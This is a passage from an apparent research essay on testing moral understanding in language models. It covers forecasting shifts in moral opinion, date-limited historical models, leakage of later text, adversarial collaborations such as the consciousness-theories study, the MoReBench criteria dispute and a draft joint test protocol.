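A live test of a model's forecasts of moral opinion needs a survey that repeats the same questions over time, as the General Social Survey has done in the United States since the 1970s. Each forecast has to name a question, a year and a result that can be clearly checked, for example that in 2036 more than half of respondents will say it is wrong to keep hens in cages.

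### Scoring the forecasts

The usual measure is the Brier score. The forecaster gives each event a probability *p*, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average, over all the events, of

(*p* − *o*)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Some events are easy to foresee, so researchers compare the model with a baseline, which is a simple method that anyone could use:

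skill score = 1 − (model's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline, and a negative number is worse than the baseline.

In this invented example, the task is to predict whether a majority will call each practice wrong in 2036. The baseline extends a straight line through past survey results, then uses the past errors of such projections to convert the result into a probability.

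| Practice | Trend baseline | Model | Majority calls it wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping hens in cages | 0.8 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Declawing cats | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Sending seven-year-olds to boarding school | 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Flying abroad for a weekend | 0.4 | 0.3 | No |

The baseline's Brier score is 0.175 and the model's is 0.0675, so the model's skill is 1 − 0.0675 ÷ 0.175, or about 0.61. But about three-quarters of the model's advantage over the baseline comes from the boarding school question. If people had continued to accept boarding schools, the model's skill would have been −0.57. A real test would need dozens of questions on issues on which opinions don't all change together.

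The meaning of a skill score depends on the baseline. Against a baseline that always predicts 50%, the model's skill would be 0.73, but the trend line, which has no moral understanding, would score 0.30. Beating the trend line is more interesting because the model must have used something other than past averages. That could still be a fact about the population, such as young people already holding the new view, so a tougher baseline would include age.

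*AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim, 2023) describes a method that might be an even tougher baseline. It combines a language model with the General Social Survey to predict people's answers to questions that the survey left out in some years or never included. Filling in a missing year is easier than forecasting, because answers are often known from the years before and after, but researchers could try extending the method to future years.

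### ProgressGym

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to treat moral change as a prediction problem. They feared that AI systems trained on today's preferences would entrench today's moral blind spots, and wanted training methods that could anticipate moral progress. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and further trained two sizes of Llama 3 on the text from each century, producing 18 models to represent people from the 13th to the 21st century.

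To compare values, the researchers wrote about 5,100 questions on morality and world view and summarised each model's answers as 19 numbers. They measured how alike two models' values were by the cosine similarity of their numbers. An AI system then had three tasks:

- Following: learn from each century's answers in turn and match that century's values.
- Predicting: match the values of later centuries too, with more weight on the distant ones.
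- Co-evolving: interact with the simulated people, whose values shift in response, and leave them closer to the values of later centuries.

Some training methods used only the current century's answers, and others extrapolated from earlier ones. For example, if the 17th-century model preferred the second of two answers (−1) and the 18th-century model preferred the first (+1), a straight line gives +3 for the 19th century, which is a strong preference for the first. The best scores were:

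| Task | Maximum | Using current answers | Extrapolating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following | 8 | 7.03 | 6.95 |
| Predicting | 45 | 31.68 | 31.33 |
| Co-evolving | 45 | 38.65 | 38.96 |

Extrapolation made almost no difference, even on the task designed to reward it. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory, and the results are weak evidence about moral foresight because the "future" that the AI system had to match was another model's answers, not recorded opinion. Llama 3 had also been trained on modern text before it became a 13th-century model, so it already had information about later history. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper about a classical Chinese model, makes the same objection to another project and concludes that a modern model adjusted on old text has no real cutoff. Qiu and colleagues also used a modern model, Mistral-7B, to clean up the old documents and translate them into modern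 English. When someone asked the 13th-century model how God and the King were related, its answer included what people believe "in many monarchies", which sounds more like an encyclopedia than a medieval person.

The researchers acknowledge that their models reflected historical values only to a limited extent. They also point out that moral change often depends on new concepts, which is a problem for any method that extends trends. The term "sexual harassment" only came into use in the 1970s, and extending trends in earlier survey answers would not have produced it. But someone in 1930 who understood why it was wrong for a boss to pester his secretary could have described the wrong without the term. A model trained only on text up to 1930 could try to do the same.

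### Models that have read nothing later

Telling a current model to ignore everything after 1930 doesn't work. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove a model's hindsight, just as a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement can't forget the war that followed. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o continued passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. Its continuations didn't match the period, even when it was given examples of the period's prose.

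Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. Göttlich and colleagues built Ranke-4B, a family of models with training cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913 (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). The largest of these models is probably talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of English text dating up to 1930 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026).

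The models trained on old text are all weak by current standards. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, talkie scored 49.8%, about the same as GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. If talkie couldn't predict moral change, we would learn little about whether today's best systems understand morality. Levine and colleagues estimate that there is enough old text to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which would allow a better test.

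A model also needs to notice which way opinion was moving before its cutoff, which it can't do if it blends the 1830s with the 1920s. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark for how well models represent the past, found talkie only modestly good at writing in the style of a particular decade. It notes that a 1930 cutoff doesn't guarantee that a model can tell one part of its corpus from another.

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a moral test of such a model. The researchers turned 12 old survey questions into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman who takes paid work although her husband could support her. Talkie had to complete each with a verdict and then, after the word "because", a reason. In an experiment with 240 people, half practised predicting talkie's answers and half GPT-5.5's. Those who practised on talkie then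 lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind and honest from 5.49 to 4.66 out of 7, while the other group's rating fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. Talkie's verdicts evidently differed from modern ones, but the study didn't ask it to forecast anything, and Yakura and colleagues warn that its answers don't establish what people in 1930 believed.

### How the future gets into old text

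Collections of old documents often contain later text. Levine and colleagues mention editorial introductions, footnotes and wrong dates, and an earlier version of talkie could list laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed after 1930. Luo and colleagues found that an early version of TypewriterLM, whose training text supposedly ended in 1913, explained that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had abolished segregation. They traced this to a likely source, the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789. Their filter had given later volumes the series' starting date. If someone had asked this model whether Americans would come to condemn segregation, its answer could have passed for moral foresight.

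Researchers can look for leaked facts by asking about later events. Under lenient marking, talkie showed some knowledge of 53.3% of events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. Luo and colleagues point out that leaked values are harder to find because there is no date or name to check. Later values can also enter after the main training. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade how well talkie's answers followed instructions, and accept that this inevitably made its behaviour more modern. A grader that marked down a contemptuous remark about women would teach the model a later attitude without mentioning any later event. Luo and colleagues reduced this risk by allowing only answers made from the words of pre-1913 documents.

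Even if every text is dated correctly, a collection can be biased towards the future, because what we preserve depends on what we care about. Evans calls this the "shadow of the future" in *Vintage Large Language Models*. If libraries kept the pamphlets of reformers who won and threw out those of reformers who lost, a model could identify the winners by counting the surviving pamphlets.

A useful control is to ask the model to forecast things nobody could work out by moral reasoning, such as the names of later presidents. If it does better than a well-informed person of the time could have, later text has leaked into its training data, and its moral forecasts are suspect too.

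A more recent cutoff would avoid some of these problems. Evans suggests testing forecasting methods on a model trained on nothing written after 2019. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper about Polish historical models, mentions a family of models built for financial forecasting, with a separate cutoff for every year from 1999 to 2024. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Malamud, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reports that making models of this kind larger closes much of the gap with ordinary ones. A model with a 2000 cutoff could forecast the General Social Survey up to the present. Researchers would have almost thirty years of earlier answers for the baseline, and could check the forecasts against more than twenty years of results without waiting.

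### Why some positions gain support

Even a model that forecasts well without any leak might be relying on sociology rather than moral understanding. Jansson, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) offer a sociological theory of which moral positions gain support. Their theory starts from the observation that liberals judge moral questions mainly by harm and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and purity. An argument about harm can therefore persuade almost anyone, while an argument about purity persuades mostly conservatives. Over time, the position with better harm and fairness arguments should gain support in both camps, and a bigger advantage should bring faster gains.

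According to Nautilus, the researchers tested this theory on 74 moral issues in American surveys from 1972 to 2016. They measured how strongly the common arguments on each side of an issue connect to care and fairness, and used the difference between the sides to explain trends in opinion. The theory explains why support for gay rights grew faster than support for abortion rights, where harm and fairness are less clear-cut.

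A simplified version with invented numbers shows how such a process differs from a straight line. Suppose 20% of people support a position, and each year arguments persuade 6% of its opponents and 2% of its supporters to switch sides. Support is 24.4% after one year and about 51% after ten, and it eventually levels off at 75%, where the gains and losses balance. If nobody had discussed the issue before, past surveys would be flat and the trend baseline would predict no change. Pontus Strimling, one of the researchers, told Nautilus that good arguments aren't enough and that people also have to be discussing the question. The theory would therefore also have to predict which questions people will start to argue about.

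Later work tests the theory's assumptions. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, gave 375 people arguments on nine issues. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, arguments about care and fairness could persuade both liberals and conservatives, while conservative arguments mostly persuaded conservatives. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, extended the theory beyond the United States, using 33 issues and survey data from 94 societies, and added liberty to the persuasive arguments.

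Some evidence suggests that people choose their arguments to fit their opinions. PsyPost reports research by Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues in which people debating women's bodily autonomy often used arguments about harm strategically rather than sincerely. This complicates the theory but doesn't refute it, because an insincere argument can still persuade listeners.

The theory is a very demanding baseline for a language model to beat. A spreadsheet could compute its forecasts using only ratings of which arguments support which position. If a language model forecasts no better than the spreadsheet, its success is weak evidence that it understands morality.

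### Predicted and justified consensus

A model could forecast moral opinion better than a spreadsheet without understanding morality, because people sometimes come to agree on views they have no good reason to hold. By 1913, several American states had laws that allowed officials to forcibly sterilise people they judged unfit to have children. Many more states passed such laws over the next twenty years, so a good forecaster in 1913 would have predicted growing acceptance. A model that saw what was wrong with forced sterilisation, and expected everyone else to see it soon, would have scored badly if its forecast was checked in 1933 and well if it was checked today.

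The test therefore assumes that better reasons tend to win moral arguments over time. Proponents can point to the abolition of slavery, but we judge abolition to be progress by the values that won, and people in 1933 could have defended compulsory sterilisation in the same way. If better reasons don't tend to win, understanding morality gives a model no advantage in forecasting, so a good score is little evidence of understanding, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

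Forecasts may also change what they predict. If a company announced that its model expected most people to condemn caged eggs by 2036, campaigners would quote it and supermarkets might switch suppliers early. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the forecasts secret and publishing only a hash, a short code computed from the file that lets anyone check later that nobody has altered it. The model's ordinary conversations are harder to deal with, because a popular chatbot that tells people cages are cruel may help make its own forecast come true. Qiu and colleagues cite research in which opinionated language models shifted their users' views, and their co-evolving task simulates this feedback.

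### Asking for the argument

In a better version of the test, the model gives a probability for each forecast, gives the argument it expects to change people's minds, and says whether that argument is good.

To mark the historical version, researchers would first list the reasons people gave for changing their minds, using letters, interviews and surveys that questioned the same people more than once. Markers would then compare the model's argument with the list, without knowing whether a model or a person wrote it. They should give no credit for saying that a practice is harmful or unfair, since the argument theory would predict that for almost any issue. On married women's work, for example, "it is unfair to women" is too general, but "a wife with her own wages can leave a violent husband" is specific enough to check against the reasons people gave.

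Asking a model whether an argument is good, as well as whether people will accept it, separates justifying a consensus from predicting it. On sterilisation, a model in 1913 might predict that voters would accept the argument about saving public money, and add that a saving doesn't entitle the state to operate on people who refuse. That would be good evidence that it wasn't just following opinion. A model that endorses every argument it expects to succeed is probably doing what the neighbours do in Tom's case, but with later opinion.

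One weakness of this variant is that opinion can change without anyone being persuaded, because older people die and younger ones answer differently, or because a war brings women into factories. Researchers should therefore use issues on which individuals are known to have changed their minds, though even then people may misreport why. Another is that the arguments that eventually won were often in print decades earlier, so a model could copy them. It is harder to tell them from the arguments that failed, so researchers could give the model old pamphlets by suffragists, prohibitionists, vegetarians and eugenicists, with the names removed, and ask which would persuade the public and which deserved to.

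### What each side should expect, and when

A proponent should expect a strong model to beat the trend and the argument theory on issues where better reasons won, and to reject some arguments that it predicts will succeed. A skeptic who thinks models recall answers should expect a date-limited model to defend the majority view of its time and do no better than the trend. A skeptic who thinks models rely on surface wording should expect the forecasts to change when a practice gets a harsher name. A skeptic who thinks models simulate a thoughtful person should expect them to do as well as thoughtful people of the period. Those people included early critics of many practices we now condemn, so they may have done quite well, and this skeptic has to say in advance how much skill would be more than simulation could explain.

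Failure to predict later moral judgments would be weak evidence against understanding. A person can see that something is wrong and have no idea when others will agree, because the timing also depends on wars, prices and newspapers. The historical test can't have a human baseline, since the people of 1913 are dead and people alive now know what happened. In the live test, people can make forecasts alongside the model for comparison.

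The live test is slow. A survey of 1,500 people has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. If the model predicts that support for a position will grow by 1.5 points a year and the trend baseline predicts 1 point, their forecasts will take about five years to differ by the margin of error. Combining dozens of issues would shorten the wait. Forecasts about practices that hardly anyone questions yet are the most interesting, but they could take decades to resolve, long after people have stopped using the model.

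## Experiments designed jointly by skeptics and proponents

Most of the other tests would take months, not decades, but one side usually designs the test, runs it and interprets the result, and the other side then objects to the design. Research on consciousness has had the same problem. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) describes how Itay Yaron, a doctoral student at Tel Aviv University, surveyed more than 400 experiments and could largely predict which theory an experiment would support from its design alone.

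One remedy is adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the term in the 1980s and used the method to work through a dispute with his colleague and wife, Anne Treisman.

### How an adversarial collaboration works

There are four steps:

1. The two sides agree on a claim that one accepts and the other denies. "Models understand morality" won't do, because Lazar and May define competence differently. "When this model judges whether Tom may open Ana's post, its verdict depends on what Ana asked for" is narrow enough.
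2. Each side writes down the result it expects and the results that would change its mind. They publish these with the plan of the experiment before anyone collects data, which is called preregistration.
3. People with no stake in the dispute collect and analyse the data.
4. The neutral team reports which predictions held. The two sides then interpret the results together or, if they can't agree, add separate comments.

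In a dispute about imitation, the most important step is for skeptics to write down before the test whether a pass would raise their confidence in the model. A skeptic who has said it would can't easily dismiss a pass afterwards as good imitation.

### A test of two theories of consciousness

The best-known example began in 2018, when the Templeton World Charity Foundation brought together supporters of rival theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when a network including the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts information about it to other areas. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's power to affect itself as a whole, and its supporters think the relevant network is mainly at the back of the brain.

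The negotiations took about nine months. The group couldn't find predictions that separated workspace theory from the higher-order theories, which also emphasise the front of the brain, so it left the higher-order theories for another project. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, sorted the possible results in advance into those that would support a theory, those that would count against it, and other negative results that would be less conclusive because they might come from the limits of the method.

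*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the first experiment. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, while watching for a few particular targets. Researchers recorded their brain activity with scanners, with magnetic sensors outside the head or, in 34 patients with epilepsy, with electrodes inside the skull. The theorists took no part in collecting or analysing the data. For the scanner and magnetic-sensor data, the neutral teams tuned their analysis on a third of the participants and tested the predictions on the rest.

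| Question | Workspace theory predicted | Result | Integrated information theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which area contains information about the picture? | The prefrontal cortex | It showed the kind of picture but mostly not which way a face was turned | The back of the brain | It showed both |
| What happens while the picture stays on screen? | Prefrontal bursts when it appears and disappears | A burst only when it appeared | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | It did, at a small share of electrodes |
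| Which areas synchronise? | Prefrontal areas briefly synchronise with areas for faces and objects | Not on the agreed measure, but yes on a second one | Areas at the back stay synchronised throughout | Only briefly |

Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the picture disappeared, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes in the main analysis showed this pattern. This was the most damaging result for the theory, and weak recordings don't explain it, because the prefrontal cortex responded strongly when the same pictures appeared. Integrated information theory was hurt most by the absence of the lasting synchrony it predicted. Its supporters could more plausibly blame the recordings, since only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that the prediction concerned, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

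Neither side conceded. Melanie Boly, who supports integrated information theory, said at the announcement that the results corroborated its overall claim, and attributed the missing synchrony to limited sampling. Stanislas Dehaene, the main developer of workspace theory, suggested that participants' minds had wandered before the picture disappeared. Kahneman, who advised the project, had predicted this, saying that when adversaries face an inconvenient result, "their IQ leaps 15 points" as they find ways to accommodate it.

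*GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing…’*, a later defence of workspace theory, argues that because every picture was clearly visible, the experiment couldn't test the theory's most central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. This is a reasonable point, but the theory's supporters had agreed to the design, and Melloni and colleagues had planned a second experiment in which people would miss some of the pictures.

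Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025), an essay by a researcher involved in a similar project, notes that the predictions concerned where and when the brain carries out the process each theory describes, and did not test either theory's core claims. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* finds more fault with the measurements than with the theories, partly because other theories share some of the predictions. A failed prediction about the prefrontal cortex also counts against some higher-order theories, so it is little evidence against workspace theory in particular. Tests of moral understanding have a similar weakness, because proponents often predict the same result as skeptics who think models simulate a thoughtful person.

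The project didn't end the hostility either. The New York Times (2025) reported that it ran into the sort of conflict it was meant to avoid, and after the first results in 2023 researchers argued publicly about whether integrated information theory was science. The work continues, and *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test both theories in non-human primates and mice.

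I still think the collaboration was worthwhile, because anyone can now see which predictions failed and compare each side's excuses with what it had agreed to. Kahneman thought such projects could be valuable even if the adversaries never changed their minds, because onlookers might. The main gap was that the adversaries had agreed on which results would count as failures, but not on how much a failure should lower anyone's confidence. Ferrante and colleagues call for a formal method of deciding this.

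### What the adversaries thought afterwards

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 people from 18 collaborations, and 29 people from 13 of those collaborations took part. About 34% said they or their adversary had changed their beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, such as having learned when each side's view holds. Nobody said the results favoured their opponent, and five people thought their opponent hadn't changed enough.

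Most respondents rated the joint work as better than their other research, and nobody rated it worse. Most found it harder than an ordinary project, but 27 would do it again, nine of them only under the right conditions. These figures are probably too favourable, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied.

The respondents recommended a neutral arbiter whom both sides trust, a detailed written agreement, and junior researchers who are less attached to either theory. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which condition was which. Isch and colleagues add that people who expect to lose may refuse to take part, and that a less prominent colleague could then represent their view.

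### Language models as assistants

Language models may make adversarial collaborations easier to set up. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), used models in a dispute about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The models extracted the competing claims from the debate, identified the main disagreements and drafted experiments, which the researchers refined into two preregistered experiments. After seeing the results, the two camps converged in their confidence in the main hypotheses. The study didn't compare the method with a collaboration without AI, so we don't know how much the models contributed.

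Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish (2026), in *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences*, used language models in place of opposing researchers. Each model represented one of three theories of how people sort things into categories and proposed experiments to separate its theory from the others. The system repeatedly chose the experiment predicted to be most informative and updated its estimate of how probable each theory was. The data were simulated, so the researchers knew which theory was true. The system always identified the true theory when the data were clean. When more than 10% of the simulated answers were random, it could no longer identify one of the three theories even when that theory was true.

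If skeptics and proponents use a language model to help design a test of moral understanding, the model is helping to write a test for itself or related models. It might suggest cases that models can easily get right, and the test items could enter a developer's training data through the conversation. It would be safer to use the model only to list the points of disagreement and have people write the cases.

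### What the MoReBench dispute cost

The dispute over MoReBench shows what can go wrong without agreed terms. Chiu and colleagues recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for judging answers to 1,000 cases. Each criterion is weighted from −3 (to be avoided at all costs) to +3 (essential). The researchers concluded that models' moral reasoning was lacking, especially in weighing considerations against one another. Their text gives an average of 41.5% for that skill, but the scores they list for it average 47.9%.

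Zhu and Lazar objected that the models and the experts had done different tasks. When three leading models also wrote criteria, they captured 83.6% to 89.0% of what the experts' criteria covered, whereas their open answers scored 68.2% to 71.9%.

Zhu and Lazar also found faults in the experts' criteria. Under MoReBench's instructions, a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include, but 44% of the 11,450 criteria they checked did not. Some criteria also included extra demands, such as that a solution be both suitable and humane, so an answer that made the main point could still lose the marks. After Zhu and Lazar had the faulty criteria rewritten, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

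GPT-5.4 identified and rewrote the faulty criteria, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. Both were among the models being scored. GPT-5.4's own score rose by 19.6 points, close to the average rise of 18.4, so its edits don't seem to have favoured it much. But a language model may write criteria that suit language models in general, and a skeptic would probably not have accepted GPT-5.4 as the editor.

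The weak models' results are awkward for both skeptics and proponents. LLaMA 3.2 3B captured 81.2% of the experts' criteria, although its open answers scored 54.4%. With the rewritten criteria, Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0%, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 90.2%. Each side can explain these scores in its own favour, but if they had recorded beforehand what models of this size should score, one side would have had to concede something. The original criteria didn't reliably separate weak models from strong ones either, since Gemma 3 4B beat Claude Sonnet 4 on them by about six points.

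Chiu and colleagues collected some human scores, but to check the criteria rather than to compare people with models. Experts wrote analyses of about 500 words for 30 cases, and their high-quality analyses scored 0.53. A second group, which argued for the opposite conclusions, scored 0.55, so the criteria don't seem to favour one conclusion. The best models did better than the experts if their scores are on the same scale, but this is uncertain because the printed formula runs from −1 to 1 while the text describes a scale from 0 to 100. Models also had an advantage in length, since longer answers tend to meet more criteria.

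Skeptics and proponents could have settled most of this in a few meetings by agreeing on the task, the criteria and who could edit them, how people would take the test, and what score a small model should get. That would have settled how good the answers are, but not what produced them.

### A draft protocol

Searches of recent preprints found many one-sided studies of moral understanding in models but no adversarial collaboration, though one may exist or be under way. May and Lazar would be natural choices to represent the opposing sides. An arbiter with no ties to an AI developer could lead a neutral team.

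They could start with one consideration, consent, and the claim that the strongest current models judge everyday cases as they do because of whether the people affected agreed. The collaboration would use four tests from earlier sections, with new cases that nobody has published:

- Paired cases would come in 300 sets like the three versions of Tom and Ana's post. A model would get a set right only if all three verdicts were right.
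- The transfer test would teach the two hospital principles in the prompt and score the gap between them in Tesk.
- Pairs like Walter's bath and the fire door would test whether impressive reasons mislead the model. A model would get a pair right only if both actions were right and each reason fitted its action.
- Researchers would swap the internal representation of Ana's request in a strong model whose weights are public.

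Rankings of wrongs are not included because passing is weak evidence, and forecasts because they take too long.

Four models would take the first three tests: the strongest from each of three developers, and one with about three billion parameters that both sides agree doesn't understand consent. Three hundred adults would answer the same questions with the same instructions. Proponents would write the prompts and try them on a third of the cases, and skeptics could veto any prompt that gave away the answer. Both sides would then use the final prompts on the remaining cases, so neither could blame the prompts for the results.

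A model would pass if it scored no more than 5 points below the average person, and fail if it scored more than 20 points below. With 200 final sets of paired cases and a model score near 80%, the margin of error would be about 5.5 points, so a result close to a threshold would need more cases. Both sides would ignore any test that the small model didn't fail, a rule that would have excluded the rewritten MoReBench.

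The internal test needs its own thresholds because people can't take it. A model would pass if its verdict and explanation both followed the swapped request in at least 80% of cases and swaps of irrelevant wishes changed its verdict in fewer than 10%. It would fail if swapping the neighbours' opinion changed its verdict in most cases. Any other result would be inconclusive, since the researchers might not have found the right representation.

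Before seeing any results, each side would also list the excuses it might make for a failed prediction and a way to check each one. For example, if Dehaene had listed mind-wandering, the neutral team could have asked participants what they were thinking about when the picture disappeared.

For the updating rule, each side would state how likely it thinks it is that a model understands consent, and how probable each outcome would be if the model understood and if it imitated. In this invented example, both sides agree on how an imitator would do:

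| Outcome | Probability if the model understands (skeptic's estimate) | Probability if the model understands (proponent's estimate) | Probability if the model imitates | Skeptic moves from 10% to | Proponent moves from 80% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 25% | 94% |
| In between | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 10% | 67% |
| Fail | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 2% | 29% |

The neutral team would release the results one test at a time. Because the tests aren't independent, both sides would write new probabilities before each release. At the end, the team would publish the confidence implied by each side's probabilities next to the confidence that side reports. A side that reports 10% when its probabilities imply 25% would have to explain the difference in print.

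Speed also matters, because the consciousness project took seven years and a language model may be out of date within one. The title of *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) suggests a remedy. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. If skeptics and proponents fix their prompts and analysis before a model is released, nobody can have adjusted them to suit that model.

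The protocol wouldn't settle whether a perfect simulation would count as understanding. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026) offers a template for disputes about theory, in which a neutral mediator keeps the discussion constructive and settles procedural disagreements. Using that template here could at least make a skeptic say whether any behaviour would change their mind.

### What each side predicts

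In the table below, "published" predictions are ones researchers have stated in print, and "implied" predictions only follow from the view. The skeptic in the table thinks that models recall answers or rely on surface wording. A skeptic who thinks models simulate a thoughtful person would mostly agree with the proponent's predictions, so few of these results would change that skeptic's mind. The table leaves out Lazar's published prediction about unfamiliar statements because a skeptic would expect the same result.

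| Test | Proponent predicts | Skeptic predicts | Would move the proponent | Would move the skeptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen dilemmas | A small drop in scores, as in people (implied) | Answers that fit the nearest familiar case (implied) | A much larger drop than in people | A drop no larger than in people |
| Paired cases | Verdicts change only when a relevant detail does (implied) | Models miss relevant changes in plain words (implied) | Scores more than 20 points below people's | Scores close to people's on sets that the small model fails |
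| Ranking of wrongs | With reasoning, order affects only wrongs that are about equally bad (implied) | Order decides many verdicts (implied) | Reversals between clearly unequal wrongs | The same ranking in both orders, though this is weak evidence |
| Transfer of a principle | The lesson carries over about as well as in people (implied) | The lesson has almost no effect without familiar words (implied) | No gap between the two lessons in Tesk, even though the model understands the story | A gap about as large as people's |
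| Impressive reasons | Actions match reasons (published by Kasat and colleagues, as what genuine reasoning would produce) | Actions systematically diverge from reasons (published by Kasat and colleagues) | Frequent mismatches, or impressive reasons that lead to bad actions | Right actions with fitting reasons in nearly every pair |
| Cross-examination | Models defend their arguments or revise them sensibly (implied) | Defences fail when someone challenges specific steps (published by Henselmans and colleagues, as what imitation would produce) | Equally good defences of the verdict the model rejected | Good defences of the chosen verdict and clearly worse ones of the rejected verdict |
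| Swapped internal activity | Verdict and explanation both follow the swapped request (implied) | The verdict follows other people's opinions, or the explanation keeps citing the old request (implied) | Either of the skeptic's predictions coming true | Verdict and explanation follow the request, and swapped opinions change nothing |
| Forecasts of moral opinion | Models beat the trend and reject some arguments that they expect to win (implied) | Models do no better than the trend (implied) | Models endorse every argument that they expect to win | Models beat both the trend and the argument theory, with no sign of leaked text |
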